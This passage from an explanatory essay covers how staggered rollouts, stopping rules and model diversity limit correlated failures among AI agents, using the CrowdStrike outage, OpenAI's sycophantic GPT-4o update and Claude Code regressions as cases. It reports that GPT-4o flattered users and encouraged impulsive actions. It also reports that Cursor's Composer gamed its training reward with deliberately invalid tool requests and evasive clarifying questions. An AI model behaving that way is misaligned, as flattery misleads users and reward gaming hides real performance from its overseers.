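A staggered rollout releases a change to successive groups of deployments, with a check before each further step. This limits common-cause failures in which one update brings the same fault to every agent. Cutting the links between agents does not prevent such failures. A supplier can stagger a rollout without the agreement of other firms. Doing so only helps with faults that come with the change, because a flaw that every deployment already has is also in the previous version.

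A developer updating 10,000 purchasing agents might begin with a small group, which engineers call a canary. This group reveals faults that appear with real suppliers and orders but not in the developer's own tests. It should include every important kind of deployment. If a fault affects only the 50 agents that buy chemicals, a random group of 100 will contain none of them about 60% of the time.

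The developer then waits, because some faults take time to appear. A 30-day wait would reveal most missing deliveries but few loan defaults.

A stopping rule, written before the release, specifies which results will halt the release. Without one, staff under pressure to release can explain away each bad sign. If the first group passes, the developer updates perhaps 10% of the agents, then half, then all. The larger groups reveal rarer faults and faults that appear only under heavy use.

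The developer also needs a tested way to return to the previous version. For a learning system, restoring the old weights may not be enough, because the new version may have left bad notes in the agents' memory or bad records in somebody's training data.

### How long the first group has to run

If a fault appears in any one deployment with probability *r* per day, the chance that it stays hidden for *D* deployment-days is (1 − *r*)ᴰ, which falls to 5% when *D* is about 3/*r*. A fault that appears once in 1,000 deployment-days therefore has a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000. If a developer with 10,000 agents updates 1% of them first, those 100 agents take 30 days to accumulate 3,000 deployment-days. If the developer updates all 10,000 at once, they take about seven hours, and the fault produces about ten failures a day.

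Updating a small group first reduces the number of failures that follow the first one, although it takes just as many failures to reveal the fault. If staff need two days to recognise the fault and restore the old version, a full release produces about 20 further failures, while the first group produces 0.2. The difference is greatest for a fault that stops every updated agent immediately, which would stop 100 agents instead of 10,000.

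Failures unrelated to the update complicate the stopping rule. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 deployment-days. A rule that halts the release at the first failure in 3,000 deployment-days will halt 26% of harmless updates. Waiting for a second failure reduces these false alarms to 4%, but raises the chance of missing the faulty update from 4% to 16%.

A small increase in a common error is much harder to detect. If agents already make a serious error on 2% of days and an update raises this to 2.1%, the extra errors reach twice the standard deviation of the total error count only after about 78,000 deployment-days, which would take a group of 100 agents more than two years.

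### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file of new attack-detection rules that crashed Windows. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them ran critical services. The faulty rules were separate from the machine-learning models in CrowdStrike's software, so the case is a comparison from ordinary software rather than a failure of a learning system.

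CrowdStrike already staggered updates to the software itself. Its own staff received each version first, then early adopters, then everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the company sent rule files, which it designed for a quick response to new threats, to all customers at once, including those who had chosen to stay on an older version of the software.

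The fault had been present for almost five months. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition in the software listed 21 inputs for one type of rule, but the program supplied only 20. The tests and the first four sets of rules sent to customers accepted any value for the missing input, so the program never tried to read it. One of the new sets required a particular value, so the program tried to read past the end of the list and the computer crashed. The months of trouble-free use were therefore no evidence that the new rules were safe.

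A short trial would almost certainly have caught the fault in CrowdStrike's update, because a computer with the new file crashed the next time Windows reported a certain kind of activity. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the roughly 8.5 million computers that crashed, and checked them before continuing, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced canary tests and now releases updates to successive groups of computers, with a waiting period after each step. It also gives customers more control over updates.

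Recovery was slow. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but did not restart those that had crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* reports that staff had to fix each computer by hand unless they could automate the process. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online again by 29 July, ten days after the update.

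### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran a small trial before it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The company nevertheless released a sycophantic version that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

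The results of OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

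A larger trial would probably have made the wrong decision look safer. People often like agreeable answers, which is partly why the training went wrong, so their approval was a poor test of the result. OpenAI could also have applied its own specification of how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the specification has an entire section against sycophancy.

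OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day, which left little time for a check between steps. The model's sycophancy was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a first stage limited to 1% of them would still have reached about five million. A week's pause at that stage might have revealed the problem, if OpenAI had looked at what the model was telling people as well as how they rated it. OpenAI has since promised tests for sycophancy and said it will block a release over concerns about behaviour even when the measured results look good.

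### Updates to Claude Code and ChatGPT in 2026

A year later, Anthropic needed weeks to explain why its programming agent, Claude Code, seemed to have got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three separate changes. On 4 March, the company reduced how long the model reasons by default. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, it told the model to write less. It reversed these changes after 34, 15 and 4 days, respectively.

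Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce, so staff were a poor first group for detecting it. Early complaints were also hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty in an earlier episode. The instruction to write less passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one of them. Anthropic now plans waiting periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable.

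Developers sometimes release an update knowing that some results are worse. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that on 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free and Go plans, to give shorter and less flattering answers. The new version made more factual errors than the version of 7 October on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a test of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. A stopping rule has to state how much accuracy a developer will give up for improvements in other behaviour, and which earlier version it will compare the update with.

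### Faults that depend on market share

A first group can't reveal a fault that appears only when many agents act together. If 1% of manufacturers' agents favour whoever replies quickly, their orders will hardly affect prices. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, pricing errors under misleading comments grew with the agents' share of the market. The danger can also appear suddenly. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, doubling the number of agents turned crashes from rare to almost certain.

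Spread between agents can also have a threshold. Suppose each affected agent contacts six others at random, and only agents with the new version can adopt the faulty pattern, which they do a quarter of the time. If a share *s* of agents has the new version, the reproduction number is 6 × 0.25 × *s* = 1.5*s*. This is 0.015 in a 1% rollout, 0.15 at 10% and 0.75 at 50%. It exceeds 1 only when more than two thirds of agents have the update, so the pattern would die out in every trial group and spread only after the last step.

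The developer can look for such a fault by simulating a market in which every agent has the new version, but the simulation's accuracy depends on how well it models the other participants. A trial in one small, separate market, such as a single region, can test the update at full market share with real participants. The developer can also count how many new cases each affected agent causes at each stage of the rollout. If the number is 0.15 when 10% of agents have the update, it would be 1.5 at full release, assuming it rises in proportion to the share of agents updated.

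### Faults that wait for a date or an event

A staggered rollout can't reveal a fault that is triggered only after the rollout ends. Suppose an update causes 10,000 purchasing agents to misread a tax rule that starts on 1 January. A rollout from March to June won't reveal the error, and all the agents will fail when the rule takes effect, regardless of when each was updated. Much the same happened at CrowdStrike, where software with a hidden fault passed through a staggered release in February, and rules sent in July then triggered the fault everywhere.

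A developer can set the clock forward to a future date in a test environment, or replay past events such as market falls and false news reports. These tests cover only events that someone has thought of. Keeping some agents on the old version until that date has passed provides a reserve only if the old version handles the event correctly. Operators can also make agents respond at different times, which gives staff a chance to stop the later ones.

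### Patterns that leave the first group

A faulty pattern may spread beyond the first group before the waiting period ends. Suppose agents running the old version can also pick up the pattern, and each affected agent passes it to an average of 1.5 others five days after picking it up. One case on the first day then leads to a total of about 32 after 30 days. If the first group contains 1% of agents, nearly all of these cases will be outside it, and restoring the old version in the first group will not correct them.

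The spread also makes the fault harder to detect. Suppose the new version gets 3% of orders wrong and the old one 1%, a difference of two percentage points. If copying raises the old version's rate to 2%, the measured difference falls to one point, even though the total harm has grown.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless habit that spread through training. The company had unknowingly rewarded its models for metaphors about goblins and similar creatures when users selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the setting as with it. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the training data for its next model, GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than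 its predecessor had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. The case shows how a habit from a small part of a system's use can reach its successor, although the setting was not a trial group and some of the spread took place within a single model.

To contain such a pattern, the developer can label everything the first group writes with its version number and keep that text out of training data until the waiting period ends. It can also compare the group with agents that have no contact with it. Blocking the group's messages also prevents spread, but the developer would then need a separate test, in a closed environment with both versions, to measure how readily other agents adopt the pattern.

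### Systems that keep learning after the check

A check applies only to the version of a system that was checked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its programming model Composer on users' reactions. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after testing it. A first group would need 14,400 deployments to accumulate 3,000 deployment-days in five hours.

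Composer learned at least two ways to avoid bad scores. It deliberately made invalid requests to its software tools on tasks it was likely to fail, because training discarded those examples. It also asked clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Monitoring revealed the second behavior, and the team changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will object. This is plausible when the model leaves code unwritten, but GPT-4o's trial users seemed to like the faulty version.

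Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. Suppose every new version makes 0.5% fewer edits than the last, and the stopping rule allows a fall of 1%. After 30 days of updates every five hours, all 144 versions will have passed, yet the model will make only about half as many edits as at the start. Comparing every version with a fixed earlier one would reveal the decline within three updates. A developer can also pause learning during the waiting period, so that the version it releases is the one it checked.

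### What caution costs

Waiting leaves deployments without improvements, and delaying a security fix can do more harm than the fault the delay was meant to catch. Suppose attackers break into one in 2,000 unprotected deployments each day. The table shows three ways to gather 3,000 deployment-days of evidence before a fix reaches all 10,000 deployments.

| First group | Waiting period | Most that can fail in the trial | Expected break-ins among the rest |
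|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 days | 100 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 1,000 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 14 hours | 5,000 | 1.5 |

A larger trial group and a shorter wait make sense for an urgent fix, though the trial will then miss faults that take longer to appear. CrowdStrike's rules were also urgent, but their fault crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial lasting minutes would have revealed it.

A staggered rollout also keeps several versions in use at once. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes how ChatGPT received new versions while the programming tool Codex and ChatGPT Work kept those from July. With three versions in a market, two agents can meet in six combinations, including pairs with the same version, and a developer testing how they interact has to cover all six. Overlapping versions can also make a problem harder to investigate. Anthropic's three changes affected different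 users at different times, which made the problem look like a broad and inconsistent decline.

When a supplier retires an old model to avoid the cost of keeping it running, many customers may have to switch at once. OpenAI's list of retirements sets a shutdown date of 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex and recommends GPT-6 Sol as the replacement for both. Customers that followed this recommendation would move from two different models to the same one. The automation service Make warned its users that workflows built on two models OpenAI was retiring would stop running after 10 August 2026.

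According to Microsoft, customers with standard deployments on its cloud service have been able to choose between automatic updates, an upgrade when their version expires, and no upgrade, in which case the deployment stops working. Microsoft does automatic upgrades region by region. For preview models, it promises at least 30 days' notice of a forced upgrade, which is only as long as the first group of 100 needs to run. The six months' notice for OpenAI's April shutdown leaves enough time for a proper rollout only if customers begin well before the deadline. Customers cannot return to the old model once the supplier has shut it down.

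Retiring a base model can also carry an old fault into its replacement. When OpenAI retires a base model, it also shuts down the versions customers have adapted from it. If the insurer's claims agent is one of these versions, the insurer has to adapt a new model and may train it on the same purchasing logs from which the old one learned to trust quick suppliers.

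## Diversity requirements

A diversity requirement requires deployments to differ in model, data, settings or supplier, or limits any one supplier's share. It prevents a joint failure only if the deployments differ in whatever causes that failure. For example, training a new claims model on the old purchasing logs changes the base model but keeps the source of the error.

Suppose ten lenders each use a credit agent. They may buy from different suppliers that have all adapted the same base model. Even different base models may have learned from much the same text. The lenders can train their agents on separate loan records, or instruct some to refuse doubtful applications and others to pass them to a person. They can also give the agents different information. An agent that reads an applicant's bank payments may catch a firm with false accounts, whatever model it runs on.

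The lenders can also vary how the agents act on their judgements without changing the judgements themselves. One agent may refuse a loan when the estimated chance of default reaches 5%, and another at 7%. One may review its borrowers daily and another monthly. These differences don't make any agent more accurate, but they can prevent all ten from withdrawing credit on the same day.

Even copies of one model can act differently if their inputs differ slightly. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents running on a model called Sol chose between options A and B. Every agent in all 24 groups chose A when the prompts contained no private number. When each prompt included a private random number, with no instruction on how to use it, only two of 24 groups were unanimous. Agents with numbers below 0.7 always chose A,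 while 44 of the 66 with higher numbers chose B. A random number can spread demand this way, but it doesn't give any agent better evidence about which supplier is honest.

The usual argument for diversity has three premises: different systems fail on different inputs, somebody can notice or outvote the failures, and the gain exceeds any loss of individual accuracy.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

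The idea that separately built systems fail on different inputs comes partly from hardware. Two copies of a part usually wear out at different times, so a spare gives protection. Software does not wear out, and according to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, extra versions of a program help only to the degree that their design faults cause independent failures.

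Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million tests. The 27 versions form 351 pairs. If each version had failed on one test in 2,000, independently of the others, two or more versions would have failed together on fewer than 90 of the million tests.

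Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) reported in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. Ganssle, who edits a newsletter for engineers, quotes the experimenters' conclusion that the model of independent errors "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". Differences in difficulty between inputs, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, would explain this result.

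Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had tested only whether failures were statistically independent. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that calculations based on independence overestimate reliability, but it does not show that extra versions are useless. The experiment also covered only one program.

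Language models have revived interest in N-version programming by making programs much cheaper to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). However, versions written by one model may share its blind spots, so they could be less independent than versions written by 27 people.

### When a vote helps

Suppose a lender asks three agents about each application and follows the majority. Each agent is wrong 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on only 0.12% of applications. If all the errors fall on a difficult tenth of applications, where each agent errs 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on 1.04%, so the vote roughly halves the error rate instead of cutting it by a factor of 17. If a set of false accounts fools each agent 90% of the time, the majority accepts it 97% of the time, so the vote does worse on that application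 than a single agent.

Lenders that make decisions separately cannot correct one another's errors by majority vote. If each of 100 lenders fails on 2% of days, an average of two fail per day whether or not they share a model. Diversity between lenders only makes it rarer for many to fail at once, so it matters most when harm grows faster than the number of failures, for example because borrowers have no other lender to turn to.

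The loss of accuracy also depends on whether each lender uses one model or takes a majority vote of several. If half of the lenders had to replace a model that is wrong 2% of the time with one that is wrong 4% of the time, the average error rate would rise to 3%. But a lender that took a majority vote of one model with the 2% error rate and two with the 4% rate would be wrong only 0.31% of the time, if the models' errors were independent.

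### Two firms and three applicants

When firms compete for the same people, diversity can improve decisions even without a vote. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available.

Suppose that two firms are hiring, and that Ann is worth $100,000 a year to either firm, Bob $40,000 and Carl nothing. An evaluation normally ranks them in that order, but one that misses Ann's strengths ranks Bob first, Carl second and Ann last. Each firm has a recruiter who makes this mistake 20% of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter. An algorithm makes it 8% of the time, but gives the same ranking to every firm that buys it.

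Ann goes unhired only if both firms misjudge her. This happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if the firms use two different recruiters, but 8% of the time if both use the algorithm. The table shows what a firm can expect to gain from its hire.

| The firm uses | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its recruiter | $68,000 | $65,600 |
| The algorithm | $72,800 | $66,000 |

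A firm gains more by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and expect $66,000 each, although each would expect $68,000 if both kept their recruiters. Their combined total would be highest, at $138,400, if only one firm used the algorithm, but the other would then gain by adopting it too.

Kleinberg and Raghavan show that this can happen however accurate the firms' own evaluators are, if two conditions hold. When two independent rankings disagree about the best applicant, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always a shared algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own evaluators, that both firms will adopt even though their combined results would be better without it.

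The proof starts with an algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it earns the same whether it adopts the algorithm or keeps its own recruiter. In the example, this algorithm errs about 8.6% of the time. If the firm keeps its recruiter, it earns less than it would against a rival with a recruiter, because the more accurate algorithm picks Ann more often. Adopting the algorithm earns it the same reduced amount. With a slightly better algorithm, each firm earns more by adopting it than by keeping its recruiter, but both still earn less than they would if both used recruiters. Once the error rate falls below 4%, sharing the algorithm is better for everyone than using two recruiters.

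The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are modest. In one case with three applicants, the shared algorithm lowers the total value of the hires by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected value is 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking errors, the effect disappears, and under another, with 15 applicants, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as a rival. The theorem also depends on scarcity. Several purchasing agents can order from the same good supplier while its stock lasts, so one firm's choice need not leave the others with a worse supplier.

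### A defence of the shared algorithm

Raghavan and the philosopher Brian Hedden later concluded in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the wider case against monoculture is weaker than many critics suppose.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that an applicant it rejects at one firm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people will be left without a job however the firms choose. With a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm gets the job at the next. Separate algorithms can shut out a group that none of them ranks near the bottom, because someone every firm ranks second may never get an offer. They also do not ensure that different people miss out each year. Suppose one firm prefers Ann, then Bob, then Carl, and the other has the opposite order. Bob is left out, and is left out again the next year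 even if both firms reverse their rankings.

This reply works where the number of places is fixed. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to lending, arguing that lenders have roughly fixed amounts to lend. But a lender may keep its money if its agent rates too few applicants as safe. If ten lenders share an agent that wrongly distrusts new firms, all ten may refuse them and lend less in total.

Another worry is that a single algorithm gives people one target to manipulate, though applicants facing many algorithms can still pick one firm and learn to manipulate its algorithm. A shared algorithm that averages many different measures might be harder to manipulate, since raising one score would have little effect on the average.

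Hedden and Raghavan accept more of the argument that separate algorithms bring more information to a decision. If the shared algorithm is only as good as each separate one, diversity gives better results. But they point out that real algorithms make correlated errors, which reduces the advantage, and that a firm can profit by finding good applicants whom a shared algorithm overlooks.

They also propose combining the separate algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, a shared algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates chose the best people. Separate algorithms did nearly as well, and a shared algorithm with only one estimate per person did worst. Averaging uses every firm's estimate in each decision, whereas a firm with a separate algorithm uses only its own.

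Hedden and Raghavan find the argument from exploration perhaps the most compelling. Suppose the best supplier happens to deliver late on its first few orders. If all purchasing agents share one record of deliveries and always choose the supplier with the best average, they may never buy from it again. If they keep separate records, some will probably see better early deliveries and continue to buy from it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that when agents choose between two options for long enough, those with shared records are more likely to miss the better one. They add that many online platforms deliberately try uncertain options, and that customers with varied tastes produce some exploration anyway.

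Much of the defence therefore depends on the combined algorithm, which they doubt firms could build, because somebody would have to collect every firm's information. Their analysis also covers exclusion, incentives and the quality of ordinary choices, but not a sudden fault that affects every user. A combined algorithm might choose better than ten separate ones on most days and still stop ten lenders at once after a faulty update.

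### Diversity in a simulated share market

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) studies sudden joint selling by simulating AI agents that manage clients' savings in 20 large US shares, based on real returns from 1990 to 2022. The agents follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Their opinions about shares have one component common to all models, one specific to the supplier and one specific to the client.

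With a very large number of clients, the effective number of independent decision-makers is

1 / {(1 − *h*)[ρ + (1 − ρ)*H*]}.

Here *h* is the fraction of the variation in opinions that comes from the client's circumstances, ρ is the fraction of the rest that all models share, and *H* is the probability that two randomly chosen agents have the same supplier. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4 and ρ at 0.48. In September 2026 one supplier had 80.5% of chatbot use, which makes *H* 0.66 and the effective number 2.0. Even if no two agents shared a supplier, the effective number would rise only to 3.5. The value of ρ comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment with seven models, so these figures are rough.

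Kohli measures extreme selling by how far the agents push down the whole market in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents managed 5% of the market, several changes affected this figure, as the table shows with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal suppliers | +0.2% (±5) |
| Large random differences in opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
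| Limit on the agents' share of trading | −35% (±4) |
| Varied settings in risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| Spread trades, trading limit and varied settings together | −63% (±4) |

Using more suppliers made no measurable difference because the agents' opinions mostly led them to sell one share and buy another. They reduced total shareholdings when automatic risk rules required it. One such rule reduces a client's holdings when prices become more volatile, and another halves them after a loss of more than 15%. Agents that use the same rule sell together even when they come from different suppliers.

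The best remedy depended on what the agents reacted to. When all of them reacted to volatility, varied settings reduced extreme selling by 65%, and slower trading reduced it by 19%. When all of them reacted to losses, slower trading reduced it by 34%, and varied settings had no clear effect. Slower trading does not always prevent a crash, however. In their own simulated market, Wang and Saxena found that splitting sales raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash, but enough agents still caused one.

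The finding about suppliers partly reflects the model's design, in which opinions seldom turn negative on all shares at once. Opinions might do so among language models given the same bad economic news. The simulation also has no investors who anticipate the agents' trades. The benefit of combining the three controls was more robust, ranging from 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions.

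### One compromised supplier

Supplier diversity greatly reduced the market's fall when Kohli gave false, pessimistic information to the agents of a single supplier for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that supplier served about 80% of agents, by 0.67% when it served 40%, and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal suppliers. When the same information reached every supplier, the fall was about as large with ten equal suppliers (1.28%) as with one dominant supplier (1.22%). The three combined controls reduced the fall with one dominant supplier to 0.64%.

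A limit on market share restricts how many agents one bad update or attack can reach, but it does not make such events rarer. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, a market with ten suppliers has a 9.6% chance of at least one compromise. The limit therefore leads to more small incidents but a smaller worst case.

### Training models whose errors do not coincide

Different models can come from a single developer as well as from several suppliers. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study whether a developer can train several accurate models from one data set without all of them failing on the same inputs. They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, the answer depends on where the errors come from.

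Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one borrower in 1,000 is sound but has an unusual business that looks risky to any model not trained on an example. A set of 3,000 records has a 5% chance of containing no such borrower, and then every model trained on it may reject all borrowers of this kind. To reduce that chance to 0.1%, the developer needs about 6,900 records. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the acceptable probability that all the models fail on a given input. Training more models on the same records does not remove this requirement.

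Other errors come from random choices during training, such as the order in which a model sees its examples. Training again with new random choices can then help. Let *q* be the probability that one training run produces a model that errs on a particular input. Let ρ now be the most often that two runs with the same random choices, but different samples of data, disagree about an input. If *q* is below one half, the probability that all *k* models err on that input is at most

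(2*q* + √ρ)*ᵏ*

for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible data sets. With *q* = 5% and ρ = 1%, three models all err at most 0.8% of the time, for at least 90% of data sets. It may seem odd that stability from one sample to another helps the models to differ. The reason is that errors in a stable method depend mainly on the random choices, and those can change without new data.

Such stability usually requires a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues consider it more efficient to train each model on a separate part of the records. If three models trained on independent data each err 5% of the time on an input, all three err together only 0.0125% of the time. Dividing a fixed number of records makes each model less accurate, but even if the individual error rate doubled to 10%, all three would err together only 0.1% of the time.

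These proofs assume correct labels. If every part of the purchasing logs marks quick suppliers as reliable, every model will learn the same faulty rule. Cohen and colleagues also leave models that share a pretrained component to future work, although most of today's agents share one. Training agents on separate records may not remove an error they inherited from a common base model.

### Which difference helps against which failure

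The table matches each cause of joint failure with the kind of diversity most likely to help.

| Cause of joint failure | More likely to help | Less likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty update or attack at one supplier | A limit on each supplier's share | Different instructions for one supplier's agents |
| A flaw in a base model | Different base models | Several suppliers that adapt the same base model |
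| Wrong or missing training records | Independently collected data | Different models trained on the same records |
| A case that misleads every model | Different evidence, such as a warehouse visit | More models reading the same documents |
| Rules that make agents act together | Varied thresholds, slower or staggered action | More suppliers |

Support for these pairings is uneven. Kohli's simulation provides direct evidence on suppliers, thresholds and timing, and theory supports using independent data. The case for using different evidence rests mostly on argument, and Zinner's two tests, described earlier, favoured changing the model service instead.

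### Measuring joint errors

The number of suppliers a regulator counts may not reflect who makes the decisions. In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), agents from three model families could trade on credit. Agents running on Llama made 86% of the purchases on credit and all the sales of collateral, while those running on Qwen never traded. If each family had supplied a third of the agents, two randomly chosen agents would have shared a family 33% of the time. Two randomly chosen dollars of credit purchases would have come from the same model family about 76% of the time.

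Across 240 economies simulated by Kohli, supplier concentration explained none of the variation in later extreme selling. An index based on the agents' combined trades, public prices and the effect of trades on prices explained 56%.

A direct test would give the same cases to every credit agent in a market and record which agents fail on each. The regulator could weight each agent by the value of the loans it decides and set a limit on how often agents responsible for more than half of that value fail together. The cases would need to resemble real applications and change regularly, so that suppliers could not train for them. To test thresholds and timing, the regulator could replay a market fall and record when each agent cuts its lending.

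The limit should apply to joint failures, not to the correlation between errors, because a supplier can lower the correlation by making its agent worse. Suppose two agents are each wrong on 2% of cases and both wrong on 1%, which gives a correlation of 0.49. If each also errs at random on a tenth of the cases it used to get right, the correlation falls to about 0.07, but the share of cases where both are wrong rises from 1% to more than 2%.

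A regulator can measure how closely firms' agents act together without the firms revealing every client's trades. In Kohli's proposal, each firm scales its agents' trades to a common variance and adds them up, and a secure program combines the firms' totals. If *S* is the combined total for *N* agents on a given day, the effective number of independent agents is *N*² divided by the average of *S*². With 100,000 clients, the random noise added to protect their privacy changed the estimate by about 0.2%.

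Tests cannot establish that joint failures are rare enough when the acceptable rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that two agents fail together less than once in 10 million decisions, a regulator would need about 30 million cases without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, similarly concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates in software on which lives depend. A limit on each supplier's share does not require this evidence, because it restricts the reach of a supplier's fault even if no test has revealed the fault.

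## Who has reason to prevent correlated failure

A limit on each supplier's market share forces some firms to give up the model they would have chosen. Few firms would switch voluntarily, because a firm that switches bears the full disadvantage of using a weaker model, while most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose two lenders each choose between model A, which makes a serious error on 2% of days, and model B, which does so on 3%. Two copies of A err on the same days, while A and B err independently. The lenders fail together on 2% of days if both choose A, but on only 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of days if one chooses B. But a lender that counts only its own failures will prefer A, whatever the other one does.

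Whether a switch is worthwhile overall depends on how much extra harm a joint failure does. Suppose each failure costs the lender $1 million, and a joint failure does further harm worth *D*, for example to businesses that cannot borrow from anyone that day. A lender that moves from A to B expects to lose $10,000 more per day, but the chance of a joint failure falls by 1.94 percentage points. The switch therefore has a net benefit overall if *D* exceeds $10,000/0.0194, or about $515,000. The lender gains only if its own share of *D* exceeds that amount. If it bears a tenth of the harm, it will switch only if *D* exceeds about $5.2 million.

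With more firms, one firm switching models may achieve nothing. Suppose ten lenders all use A, and businesses get into difficulty whenever at least half of the lenders fail. If one lender moves to B, the other nine still fail together on 2% of days. If five move, businesses get into difficulty more often, on 4.9% of days, because half the lenders now fail whenever either model errs. A three-way split works better, but no lender can bring it about alone. If four lenders use A, three use B and three use an equally good third model, at least half fail only when two models err on the same day, which happens on about 0.2% of days.

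### Banks that become safer and more alike

Bank regulators are familiar with a similar conflict. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that when banks spread their investments, each becomes less likely to fail, but a crisis that hits them all becomes more likely.

An example shows how both can happen. One bank lends only to farmers and another only to shops. Each year, each kind of loan has a 9% chance of losing a tenth of its value and a 1% chance of losing a fifth, independently of the other kind. A bank fails if it loses more than 8%, so each bank fails in 10% of years, and both fail in 1%. If each bank instead holds half of each kind, it loses only 5% when one kind loses a tenth, and survives. The banks now fail only if at least one kind loses a fifth or both lose a tenth, which reduces each bank's yearly risk of failure from 10% to 2.8%.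 But because they hold the same loans, they always fail together, so the risk of a joint failure rises from 1% to 2.8%.

The economy can usually absorb one bank's failure, but the damage tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail. In the example, a regulator should prefer the specialised banks if a joint failure does more than ten times as much harm as a single one. Wagner found that when joint crises do such extra harm, full diversification is no longer best, and the best degree of diversification can be arbitrarily low.

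Lenders that combine several AI models can create the same problem. Suppose three lenders can choose among three models, each wrong on 2% of applications, independently of the others. If each lender uses a different model, all three lenders are wrong on 0.0008% of applications. If every lender follows the majority of the three models, each is wrong on only 0.12%, but they are all wrong on the same applications, so joint errors are about 150 times as common. Following the majority is still better unless a joint error does more than about 50 times the harm of one lender's error.

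### Firms that do pay for joint failure

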